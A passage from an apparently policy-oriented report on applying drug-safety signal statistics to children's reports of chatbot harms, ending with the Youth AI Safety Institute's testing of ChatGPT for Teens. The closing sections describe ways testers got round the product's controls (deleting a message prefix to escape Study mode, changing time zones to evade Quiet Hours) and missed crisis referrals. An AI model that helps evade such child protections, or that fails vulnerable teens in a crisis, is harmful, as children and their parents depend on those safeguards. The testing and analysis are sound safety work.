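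Comparing reports about teen and adult accounts could show whether the protections on teen accounts work. Because the system collects reports about children, its adult-account reports would involve children who gave a false age or used a parent's login. Suppose Chatbot A has 250 reports about teen accounts, 15 of which involve encouragement of self-harm, and 150 about adult accounts, 25 of which do. The shares are 6% and 16.7%, so the PRR for adult accounts is 2.8. The teen protections may be preventing some harm, but the difference could also arise because children who evade age checks are older or start more dangerous conversations. Analysts could include reports from actual adults to see whether children respond differently to the same product. However, that comparison would be harder to interpret because parents report on behalf of children, while adults report their own experiences.

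An operator can learn most from comparing a model version with the previous one. The product's name, purpose and many of its users stay the same, so fewer other differences could explain a change. If 8 of 200 reports about the old version involved self-harm, compared with 32 of 200 about the new version, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would be 4.0, which would be a good reason to replay the reported conversations on both versions. Publicity could still affect one version more than the other, and some reports about the new version will not have arrived yet. Operators can make this comparison only if reports identify the version.

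### How well the methods perform on children's reports

Researchers measure how well these methods work by testing them on drug-reaction pairs that other evidence has already settled. Osokogu, Dodd and colleagues (2016), in *Drug Safety Monitoring in Children*, did this with 115,674 FAERS reports about people under 18. Their reference list had 37 confirmed reactions and 90 pairs for which they had found no evidence of a link.

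| Method and threshold | Real reactions flagged | Unconfirmed pairs correctly left unflagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR: lower end of interval at least 1, at least 5 reports | 37.9% | 83.8% | 0.731 |
| EBGM: score at least 2.5, EB05 at least 1.8, at least 3 reports | 17.2% | 91.9% | 0.745 |
| Number of reports alone | – | – | 0.634 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen real reaction higher than a randomly chosen unconfirmed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Both methods were better than guessing, but at the thresholds regulators used, the PRR missed about six in ten real reactions and the EBGM about eight in ten.

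Neither method was significantly better than counting reports. Osokogu and colleagues suggest that their test may have been too small to detect a difference. The test also used known reactions, which people report more readily, so a plain count looks better than it would for a new problem. The result is still a reason to display the count beside every ratio.

False alarms would take up much of the staff's time. Suppose analysts test 1,000 combinations of AI product and harm, and 50 reflect real problems. If the PRR performed as it did in the study, it would flag 19 of the 50 real problems and about 154 of the other 950. Only about one flag in nine would be correct, and it would miss 31 real problems. Staff would therefore need other ways to find problems, such as reading every serious report.

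Cutroneo and colleagues consider the method most useful for rare conditions that, when they occur, are often caused by drugs, and weaker for common conditions such as heart disease. Low mood and poor sleep are common in teenagers who never use a chatbot, so many reports linking them to one will be coincidental. A code such as "encouraged self-harm" describes something the product did, so coincidence cannot explain those reports in the same way. Analysts should therefore calculate ratios for behaviour codes as well as for outcomes.

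### Whether to analyse age groups separately

A 9-year-old and a 17-year-old may use the same chatbot very differently, so analyzing all ages together could hide a harm that affects one age group. Osokogu and colleagues split their reports into newborns, infants, children aged 2 to 11 and adolescents. They found four real reactions that were missed in the combined data, including an association between ibuprofen and low platelet count that appeared only in adolescents. They also found that the combined flag for ibuprofen and liver injury came from adolescents, not younger children.

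Calculating a ratio for each age group and then averaging them did not help. The AUC fell slightly, to 0.688 for the PRR and 0.683 for the EBGM, though the decrease could have been due to chance. Averaging can hide differences between age groups that separate ratios would show. PROTECT also found that separate results for each age group and country worked better than combined estimates adjusted for age and country.

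*Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (2023) tested separate age groups on FAERS reports from 2015 to 2017 and was not limited to children. Splitting by age produced 78 signals, 34.5% more than the combined analysis. It also found a larger share of the real reactions, and a larger share of its signals were correct. But its c-statistic (equivalent to the AUC) was only 0.468, slightly worse than chance, and this was the highest of any subgroup analysis. The extra signals are encouraging, but the low c-statistic is a reason not to rely on the ratios to rank them.

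Searching reports by age can find safety signals when specialists examine the results. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* (Star, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) describes one such search by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. It started with 55,108 combinations of drug, reaction and children's age group, ranked using vigiRank, a score that takes account of disproportionality, how complete and recent the reports are, how many countries they come from, and whether they include a written account. A team including a paediatrician reviewed 472 combinations in a week. Of these, 62% were already well known and 32% had a more likely explanation or too little information. Twenty-seven were potential signals, and closer study of those led to eight confirmed signals.

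Some of the team's best leads were combinations of drugs and events that did not stand out in the data for all ages. One filter selected such combinations if they were also missing from drug labels. About 10% of these became potential signals, compared with 5% of the combinations selected simply because the events were serious. Of the eight final signals, one concerned young children who accidentally swallowed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and three later led to changes in product labels.

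A reporting system for AI products should therefore calculate ratios for separate age groups, perhaps 12 and under, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17, alongside the combined figure. But smaller groups provide less evidence. In Osokogu and colleagues' study, the methods were no better than chance for newborns and infants, and a plain count of reports did about as well or better for infants. Star and colleagues found no potential signals in children under two. If a harm has six reports across three age groups, every group may fall short of the usual minimum of three. For the youngest chatbot users, reading every report may work better than calculating ratios.

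Analysts can also limit the analysis to reports that give an age. Osokogu and colleagues started with 4.3 million reports and had to exclude 1.4 million because the age was missing.

### Why none of these ratios measures risk

The formulas use only reports and don't account for how many children used each product, so a PRR of 3.33 does not mean that Chatbot A is 3.33 times as likely as other products to encourage self-harm. Suppose 2 million children use Chatbot A and 50,000 use Chatbot C, another companion app. Chatbot C has 500 reports, ten of them about encouragement of self-harm, so its PRR is only 0.42. But it has 200 such reports per million users, while Chatbot A has 20. Even those rates would not measure risk unless people were equally likely to report harm from either app.

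The ratio also depends on a product's other complaints. If Chatbot A's developer fixed a fault that had produced 200 of the original 400 reports, none of them about self-harm, the remaining 40 self-harm reports would make up 20% of the total. The PRR would double to 6.67 although the app had become safer. If the operator instead added a report button and received 400 more reports about minor problems, the PRR would fall to 1.67 although no child would be safer. A regulator that rewarded low ratios would give operators a reason to collect trivial complaints.

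Researchers have compared disproportionality results with the risks measured in more rigorous drug studies. Cutroneo and colleagues report moderate to weak correlations, and only for certain kinds of reaction. They advise against using the ratios to compare the safety of drugs. A ratio below 1 may result from masking or underreporting, so it is not evidence of safety.

Published drug studies often ignore these limits. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 randomly chosen disproportionality studies, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link, failed to deal properly with bias, or used the results to compare drugs or advise doctors. To improve such studies, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a guideline called READUS-PV. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Hauben and Khouri, 2024)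 describes its 32 recommendations for the main text of a paper and 12 for the abstract, which is the only part many people read.

READUS-PV covers how to report an analysis but makes no recommendations on how to carry one out, as *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* points out. A researcher could follow every item in the guideline and still choose a poor comparison group, though readers could spot the problem more easily. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* adds that nobody has yet shown that the guideline reduces false positives.

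Anyone publishing ratios for AI products could follow the same approach. They should give all four numbers in the table, the comparison group, the threshold and the dates covered, and explain how they handled duplicate reports and publicity. A regulator could accurately write that encouragement of self-harm makes up 10% of reports about Chatbot A and 3% of reports about other products, and that staff are investigating, but it should not write that Chatbot A is three times as dangerous.

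## Testing reports over time and estimating how often harm occurs

A reporting system for children's AI products would receive new reports every week, and analysts would want to check them as they arrived. But each check is another chance for a random cluster of reports to look like a problem. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if analysts run it once. If they run it 50 times, each time on all the reports received so far, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 32%. A system that monitored 100 combinations of product and harm this way for a year would raise false alarms for about 32 of them, even if no product had become more harmful.

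Analysts could avoid this by waiting until the end of the year, but a faulty product would stay in use meanwhile. Sequential tests let them check as often as planned by requiring stronger evidence at each check, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%.

### Observed and expected events

Many sequential tests start from an observed-against-expected analysis, which compares the number of events among a product's users with the number that would have happened anyway. Suppose a million teenagers use a companion app for a year, and the background rate of a certain type of hospital admission is 10 per 100,000 teenagers a year. The expected number is

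1,000,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 100

so about 100 users would be admitted even if the app had no effect. Chance alone would usually put the count between 80 and 120. A journalist who found 90 of these cases would have 90 distressing stories but no evidence that the app had raised the risk.

The expected number depends on how long the teenagers were at risk. If a million teenagers each tried the app once, and researchers counted only admissions in the following week, they should expect about two. The background rate also has to match the product's users. If unhappy teenagers are drawn to the app and have twice the usual risk, the expected number is 200. A count of 150 would then look like a 50% excess over the general population, even though it was lower than expected for the app's users.

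Because of underreporting, incident reports are a poor source for the observed count. Twenty reports would look low beside the expected 100, but if people reported only 6% of events, those 20 would represent about 333. Researchers therefore prefer hospital or insurance records, which capture most serious events whether or not anyone suspects a cause. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used such records to estimate background rates and measure rates in a risk period after vaccination, then compared the two every month with a sequential test.

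### How maxSPRT works

The Korean researchers used the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, the US network whose records Miller and colleagues compared with VAERS, developed it for its own monitoring. For counts of rare events, analysts calculate a log likelihood ratio at each check:

LLR = c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ)

where c is the observed number of events so far and μ is the expected number. If c is no larger than μ, they set the LLR to 0, because they are looking only for increases. The LLR measures how much better a raised rate explains the count than the background rate does. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, analysts calculate a critical value before monitoring starts, based on the false-alarm rate they will accept, the number of checks and the amount of data they expect. They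 declare a signal as soon as the LLR exceeds that value.

For the million teenagers, a critical value of about 3.95 would keep the chance of a false alarm in the year to 5%, however often analysts checked. After 29 days they would expect about eight admissions. Suppose there were 14. An ordinary test would call this significant, since a count of 14 or more has only a 3.4% chance when the expected number is eight. But the LLR is

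14 × ln(14/8) − (14 − 8) = 1.83

which is well below 3.95, so they keep watching. If the excess continues at the same rate, they will have 35 admissions by day 73, against 20 expected. The LLR is then 4.59, and they declare a signal. If the early excess was a coincidence, it will probably fade before the LLR gets that high. The price of fewer false alarms is a delay of several weeks in detecting a real problem.

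The method has performed fairly well on known drug risks. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that Brown and colleagues tested maxSPRT with six years of data on about eight million members of US health plans. The method found the known risks of four of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs included as negative controls.

MaxSPRT controls only errors due to chance. When the Datalink's researchers tried sequential testing on old data, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had led them to expect the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this mainly to changes over time in recorded seizure rates, which most likely occurred because the organisations had become better at collecting data. Similarly, if an operator became better at detecting suicidal messages,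 a new model version could appear to produce more crises than the old one even if it didn't.

A second problem is that old records change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential methods assume data already tested will stay the same. But in an incident database, staff will merge duplicates, correct ages and add late reports about earlier months. Analysts should at least keep a dated copy of the data used in each test, so they can tell whether a signal came from new events or from revised records.

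If nobody knows how many children use a product, analysts can still run maxSPRT on reports of harm by using reports about similar products to calculate the expected number of reports. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* did this for pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, using comparison groups that ranged from hernia mesh to all other devices. The result has the same weaknesses as a disproportionality ratio, including sensitivity to publicity.

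### Controlling false discoveries across many products

A regulator that monitored 1,000 combinations of product and harm, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, could get 50 false alarms. It could divide the 5% among all the combinations, but a limit of 0.005% for each would make real problems very slow to detect. It could instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. At a rate of 10%, a regulator with 30 flags should expect about three or fewer to be due to chance.

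Hankin and Bartroff (2024), in *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence*, developed a way to do this as data arrive and illustrated it with the UK's Yellow Card data. Their procedure follows all the combinations at once until the evidence on at least one crosses a boundary, then ranks them by strength of evidence. The strongest must pass the strictest threshold, and each one after it faces a less strict threshold, until one fails. With 1,000 combinations and a target of 10%, a common set of thresholds starts at 0.01% for the strongest result and 0.02% for the next, before an adjustment for overlap.

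Overlap matters because one report can count towards several combinations. A report that a chatbot encouraged self-harm and told the child to keep it secret counts towards two, so a single false report could produce two false flags. With 1,000 combinations, the best-known method for controlling false discoveries can, in the worst case, have a false discovery rate about 7.5 times its target, or 37% instead of 5%. Hankin and Bartroff calculate a smaller worst-case factor for their own procedure and set the thresholds to allow for it. In simulations, their procedure needed on average 45% to 65% less data than methods that use a fixed sample size.

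Some versions of the procedure also stop monitoring a combination once the evidence looks reassuring. That would be risky for chatbots, because the operator could release a worse model the following week. A regulator should use a version that stops early only to flag a combination, and should start a new test after each major update.

### When one age group sends more than its share of reports

Sequential tests can also show whether a product harms some children more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) shows how to do this with reports about a single product.

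Analysts begin with a reference population, meaning everyone who could have reported, such as all the children who use a chatbot. They need to know each group's share of that population. They then test whether the group's share of the reports is more than β times that share. If 13- to 15-year-olds are 30% of a chatbot's child users and β is 1.75, analysts test whether that group accounts for more than 52.5% of the reports.

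A group could exceed that share because it is harmed more or because it reports more. To separate the two explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of real harms:

ρ = Pr(report) / Pr(harm)

The ratio can be above 1 because mistaken reports count too. If the group's ratio is at most b times the ratio for all users, then the group's relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users) is at least β/b.

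The proof is short. By Bayes' rule, a group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. Each reporting rate is a report-to-incidence ratio multiplied by a rate of harm. Therefore

share of reports / share of users = (group's ρ / average ρ) × relative risk

The left side is at least β, and the first term on the right is at most b, so the relative risk is at least β/b. In the paper's example, b is 1.25, meaning no group produces over 25% more reports per harm than average. If a test finds a group overrepresented by a factor of at least 1.75, that group's relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, or 40% above average.

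#### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues tested the method on myocarditis, the heart inflammation that COVID-19 vaccines caused in some young men. They took VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis in the order they arrived, and used national vaccination figures to estimate the shares of 29 age and sex groups. They then ran three sequential tests, each with a 10% limit on the chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. With β set at 2, the tests flagged two groups after these numbers of reports:

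| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate z-test | 34 (22 February 2021) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| Exact z-test | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |

The z-tests compare a running count with a threshold. The approximate version is faster, but its error limit holds only for large samples. The betting test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each report coming from the group. It flags the group if the gambler reaches $290. If the group is not overrepresented, the gambler expects no profit and has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching that amount. With 29 groups, the chance of any false flag is therefore at most 29/290, or 10%.

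With β increased to 3, the tests needed 70 to 111 reports to flag the men and 302 to 612 to flag the boys. They flagged the boys later partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until 10 May. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the approximate test flagged a group within 100 reports every time, the betting test about 80 times and the exact test about 20 times.

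These are impressive results for so few reports, but the researchers already knew which disease to look for. In early 2021, that idea would have had to come from doctors' published case reports. The vaccination figures also did not break down age and sex together, so the researchers estimated the share of young men by multiplying the share of young people by the share of men.

To choose β here, they assumed that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reporting, rather than using the β/b result. Under that assumption, a group that exceeds twice its expected share of reports must include some real cases. This works for myocarditis because the condition is very rare without the vaccine. For chatbots, as with disproportionality ratios, the method would suit reports of a behaviour such as encouraging self-harm better than reports of a common outcome such as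 low mood.

#### Trying the method on chatbot users

Suppose a chatbot has 500 reports of encouraging self-harm, and 320 concern 13- to 15-year-olds, who are 30% of its child users. The group has 64% of the reports, or 2.13 times its share. To test for β = 1.75 across three age groups, with a 5% limit on false flags, the exact z-test requires a count of at least

500 × 1.75 × 0.30 + ½ × √(2.07 × 500 × ln[3 × (2 + log₂ 500)² / 0.05]) ≈ 310

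The first part, 262.5, is the count at exactly 1.75 times the group's share. The second part, about 48 reports, allows for chance and repeated checks. Since 320 is above 310, the test flags the group, and if b is 1.25, the group's risk of this harm is at least 1.4 times the average.

The value of b is the weakest part of the argument. Parents probably read a 13-year-old's messages more often than a 17-year-old's, and a news story about a 14-year-old could prompt parents of children that age to report. If the younger group produced twice as many reports per harm as average, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 1.75/2 = 0.875, which would not be evidence of a higher risk. Dai and colleagues' experiments suggest that a b of 1.25 may be too low. They simulated complaints from about 183,000 mortgage applicants under three assumptions about who would complain. Depending on the assumption, the highest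 ratio of reports to harms in any group was 1.4, 2.3 or 2.7 times the average. Under the least favourable assumption, one set of tests flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal.

A regulator could estimate b by surveying children of different ages about what harms they experienced and whether anyone reported them. Until it has the survey results, it should publish the minimum risk for several values of b.

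The reference population could also be wrong, because operators' records list some children as adults. If 13- to 15-year-olds were really 40% of child users, their 64% of reports would be only 1.6 times their share of users, and the test would not flag them. The method cannot detect a product that harms every age group equally, because it compares each group with the average.

### The user data that companies publish

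Drug regulators can often use health records to find out who takes a medicine. The European Medicines Agency's *Use of GLP-1 medicines shifts towards obesity treatment in Europe* (2026) announced a study of who received one group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs and how patients used them over ten years. For chatbots, the equivalent data have to come from surveys and companies.

Surveys give approximate numbers of users. According to Scientific American, 59% of the teenagers surveyed by McClain and colleagues used ChatGPT, 23% used Gemini and 20% used Meta AI. If there were 20 million American teenagers, about 11.8 million would be ChatGPT users. But teenagers cannot say which model version they used, and few could accurately estimate how many hours they used it.

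OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. Teenagers spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

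These figures are useful, but nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them without knowing how many teenagers they describe. Even 2% of 11.8 million is 236,000 people. The average also doesn't show how unevenly teenagers use the product. If 2% spent three hours a day on it, they would account for 3.6 of the average 15 minutes, or about a quarter of all use. The figure on breaks needs a comparison, because many conversations would have ended within five minutes without a reminder. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by randomly withholding it from some ordinary conversations, such as those about homework.

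Other published numbers have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, but that total includes adults. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. The same teenagers may also talk to it about despair, so this figure doesn't measure how many use it for emotional support.

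The number of teenage users is partly an estimate. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company places people in the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. If better software moved a million more accounts into that version, the apparent number of teenage users would rise even if no new teenagers had started using ChatGPT.

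Operators should supply the reporting system with monthly counts of child users by age group, country and model version, and state how they determined age. They should also give the distribution of children's hours of use and the approximate share spent on schoolwork, companionship and emotional support. A regulator could publish rounded totals if companies considered the exact figures commercially sensitive.

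### How the FDA dismissed a suspected suicide risk

Better counts help detect a signal, but researchers usually need a separate study to confirm or dismiss it. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* notes that rapid sequential monitoring can control for confounding only to a limited extent. It recommends following up with a large cohort study, which tracks groups of people who did and did not use a product.

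GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy and Zepbound show how reports can be tested over time. Three approved for weight loss carried a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the start because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. A 2023 Reuters review found 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour involving the new drugs in the FDA's database since 2010, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*.

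The 265 reports could have been a small fraction of the cases the drug caused, or they could all have been coincidental. If 5% of adults have suicidal thoughts in a year, 50,000 of a million patients would have them even if the drug had no effect.

The FDA began a closer investigation in July 2023. Its first review of clinical trials found no link, but individual trials had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. According to the FDA (2026), the agency then took two further steps:

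- It combined 91 trials with 107,910 patients, of whom 60,338 had received a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 a placebo. The drugs did not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or other psychiatric problems such as depression and anxiety.
- It used insurance claims to compare intentional self-harm in 1,161,983 people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug and 1,081,155 who had started a different type of diabetes drug. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it found no increase, including among patients who also had obesity.

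Random assignment in the trials dealt with confounding, and the claims study added far more people in ordinary care. The claims study also compared patients on two diabetes drugs, which was fairer than comparing patients with healthy people. But insurance claims miss untreated self-harm and rarely capture suicidal thoughts, and the study did not include people who took the drugs only to lose weight.

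On 13 January 2026 the FDA concluded that there was no evidence of increased risk and asked the manufacturers to remove the warning. In November it required a new warning for the same group of drugs, about a possible increase in a rare but serious eye condition (FDA, *MedWatch Alert*, 2026). The new warning covers 12 drugs and followed an FDA investigation (Coffey, *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s*, 2026). Investigation can therefore lead a regulator to dismiss one suspicion about a product and take another more seriously.

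### Studying a chatbot in the same way

The suicide investigation took two and a half years. An operator might replace a chatbot's model several times in that period, so researchers would need to record which versions each child used. Regulators might also have to act before the study was finished.

A cohort study could compare teenagers who start using one companion app with teenagers who start using another. Researchers would match the two groups on age and earlier mental health and, with consent, follow their health records. Medical records seldom mention chatbots, so the apps' operators would have to supply the dates and hours of use.

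Rare outcomes require very large studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 events per 100,000 a year, researchers would need to follow about 784,000 teenagers in each group for a year. If the outcome affected 1% of teenagers and the app raised that to 1.5%, about 7,700 in each group would be enough. Researchers should therefore start with more common outcomes, such as emergency mental health visits, and look at deaths only in very large datasets.

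Chat logs can show more quickly how often the product behaves badly, which is a narrower question. Companies already analyse logs on a large scale. OpenAI's economists studied over 1.5 million messages from about 130,000 users, according to Briefly's *3 things we learned from OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT*. For a safety study, an outside body could write the question and the operator could run the analysis on its own computers, so that only totals by age group and model version left the company. The FDA's claims study worked similarly with ten organisations that held the patients' records.

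Totals can still reveal something about a child if the groups are small. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise, so that including or removing one child barely changes the published result. Noise that shifts each count by about three would not matter when comparing 320 harmful conversations under a new version with 80 under the old one. The same noise would make a count of two meaningless, so investigators would need another way to study very rare failures.

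The software that sorts the conversations will also make mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 64 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so its total will be more than twice the true number. Independent reviewers should read a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations, with names removed, to measure these errors and correct the total.

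With the corrected total, a regulator could tell within days instead of years whether an update had made the product worse.

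## Using reports in safety ratings of models

Parents choosing a chatbot are unlikely to study statistics on incident reports, but they may look for a safety rating. The chief source of such ratings for AI products is the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media launched in May 2026 with an annual budget of $20 million, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026). If the institute's ratings took families' reports into account, parents could learn about harms its testers missed.

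### How the Institute rates a product

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how its researchers assess a product. They ask the company that makes it for information and go ahead whether or not it answers. They then write a test plan and pose as teenagers, from curious to vulnerable to provocative, using accounts registered to that age where possible. Because a chatbot's answers vary, they often repeat a prompt. The company sees the findings before publication and can correct factual errors, but it cannot change the rating.

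The researchers judge each product against eight principles, such as keeping children safe and using data responsibly, and rate its risk on each as Minimal, Low, Moderate, High or Unacceptable. They also test for "Red Lines", harms that could be extreme or irreversible. The current Red Lines are facilitating suicide or self-harm, sexual exploitation, access to dangerous substances and disordered eating, and reinforcing beliefs detached from reality. A product must detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.

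Researchers rate each harm on its severity and likelihood. They do not average the results into an overall rating, because good privacy settings should not make up for a failure that could kill a child. A limited harm counts as Moderate at worst, even if they expect it to happen. A severe harm counts as High if it is unlikely and Unacceptable if it is merely infrequent. The published method does not define these likelihoods as percentages, so the rating depends heavily on the researchers' judgement.

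This process has no stated step at which a family's report prompts a test or changes a score. The test plan draws on the product's purpose, expert advice, existing benchmarks and examples of real conversations between children. Crisis Text Line, a free text-message support service, also brings some experience of real crises to the standards it helps set for self-harm and emotional manipulation, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards*. Researchers do ask, in a set of questions about transparency, whether the company reports incidents, takes feedback and offers a remedy when something goes wrong, so having a reporting channel can affect a product's rating.

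### The rating of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a collection of settings, instructions and filters, not a separate app. The company promised stronger protections, including new alerts to parents about eating disorders, in addition to the existing ones about suicide and self-harm. On launch day, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how long alerts took to reach parents and how often they failed.

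The Institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts since July, so it could run the same prompts again after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half of them before the launch. On 7 October it rated ChatGPT an Unacceptable Risk for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer a safe version. Common Sense Media (2025) had rated ChatGPT High Risk a year earlier. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* gives these ratings for the eight principles:

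| Principle | Risk | A main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep kids and teens safe | Unacceptable | Missed crisis referrals |
| Put people first | Unacceptable | Parents could not rely on alerts |
| Be effective | High | Teenagers could easily avoid Study mode |
| Support human connection | High | The chatbot still talked like a friend |
| Use data responsibly | High | Teenagers' chats train models by default |
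| Be transparent and accountable | High | Some announced features arrived weeks late |
| Prioritise fairness | Moderate | Referrals varied widely between conditions |
| Be trustworthy | Moderate | It sent teenagers to a doctor, then offered to do the doctor's job |

The crisis results counted most. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts needed a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service.

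| ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If each percentage comes from 201 independent answers, chance could easily explain the three-point fall in answers with any resource, but probably not the ten-point fall in answers with a hotline. The teen settings may not have caused either fall, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The finding that ChatGPT fell short of 95% is more certain, because it doesn't depend on comparing the rounds. On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT gave a resource 88% of the time in both rounds.

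In the alert tests described earlier, none of the more than a dozen new accounts that researchers used, all linked to parents' accounts, produced an alert. The wider testing produced four alerts, all from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis message and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on the topic, but neither showed the parent when the conversation had taken place. The researchers concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

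Other controls were easy to get around. Parents can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor a teenager instead of supplying answers, but if the teenager deleted a prefix from the message, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Changing a device's time zone bypassed Quiet Hours, when the app should be unavailable. Testers also sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13.

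Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused sexual roleplay and generally did not give instructions for self-harm or restrictive eating. Clinicians judged much of what it wrote in a crisis to be sound.

### OpenAI's reply

According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI responded that most of the testing may have started and finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. OpenAI had told the Youth AI Safety Institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and it then added this requirement to its help pages. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusions. Fowler (2026), a member of the Institute's staff, added in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe.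 We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some failures came well after that window.

This objection seriously weakens the alert test. The assessment does not report how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If k such accounts produce no alerts, the true alert rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/k) at 95% confidence, the exact form of the rule of three. That is 22% for 12 accounts, but 63% for three. The four successful alerts do not help distinguish the Institute's explanation from OpenAI's, because accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had presumably also been linked for weeks. Both explanations therefore predict the same results. Researchers could distinguish them by linking new accounts, waiting a day and running the test again.

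The overall rating would probably stay the same without the alert test. Teenagers get the teen version whether or not a parent links an account, so a linking delay does not explain missed crisis referrals. The delay is also a fault for parents. A mother who links the accounts because she is worried about her son tonight would get no alerts for the first three hours, and the help pages did not mention the delay until October.

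*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports three more objections from OpenAI. One was that its own, larger dataset shows more hotline information appearing to under-18s over the period. That could be true even if the Institute's results are also right. In the tests, hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts, and ChatGPT gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that did not need one. A rising total does not show that the children who need help are getting it, and the same is true of the referral counts under California's SB 243.

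OpenAI also explained that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, with some extra protections in the meantime. The seven-day test therefore shows that a child can spend at least a week in the adult version, but it doesn't show that the system never works. On Study Hours, the company said it deliberately lets teenagers leave Study mode. The two sides agree on what this feature does but disagree about what a parental control should be.

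Reports from families could help show whether parents are alerted when a teenager discloses a crisis for the first time after months of homework chats, as a typical teenager might. The tests did not cover this case, because the test accounts had either no history or weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute suspects that an alert would be no more likely in this case than in the tests. Parents who found such a conversation without having received an alert could report it, and OpenAI could confirm when the accounts were linked.

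### Crash tests, complaints and defect investigations

Common Sense Media (2026) modelled the Institute on independent crash testing, which lets buyers compare cars and gives manufacturers a standard to meet. Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, told Hendrix that carmakers eventually learned that safety attracts customers, and so competed to improve it.

The comparison to crash testing holds in that the results are public and the testers are outsiders, though critics question the Institute's independence. The Youth AI Safety Institute says in *We're crash-testing AI* that its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The harsh rating of ChatGPT suggests that OpenAI's money did not lead to leniency.

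A chatbot safety test can establish less than a car crash test. A laboratory crashes every car into the same kind of barrier at the same speed, and cars of one model have the same frame. But a chatbot's answers vary, and the operator can change the chatbot overnight. Torney, in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, acknowledges that a full assessment can take weeks and that the product may have changed by the time the rating appears. He also accepts that a researcher using a test account differs from a teenager who uses the product in daily life.

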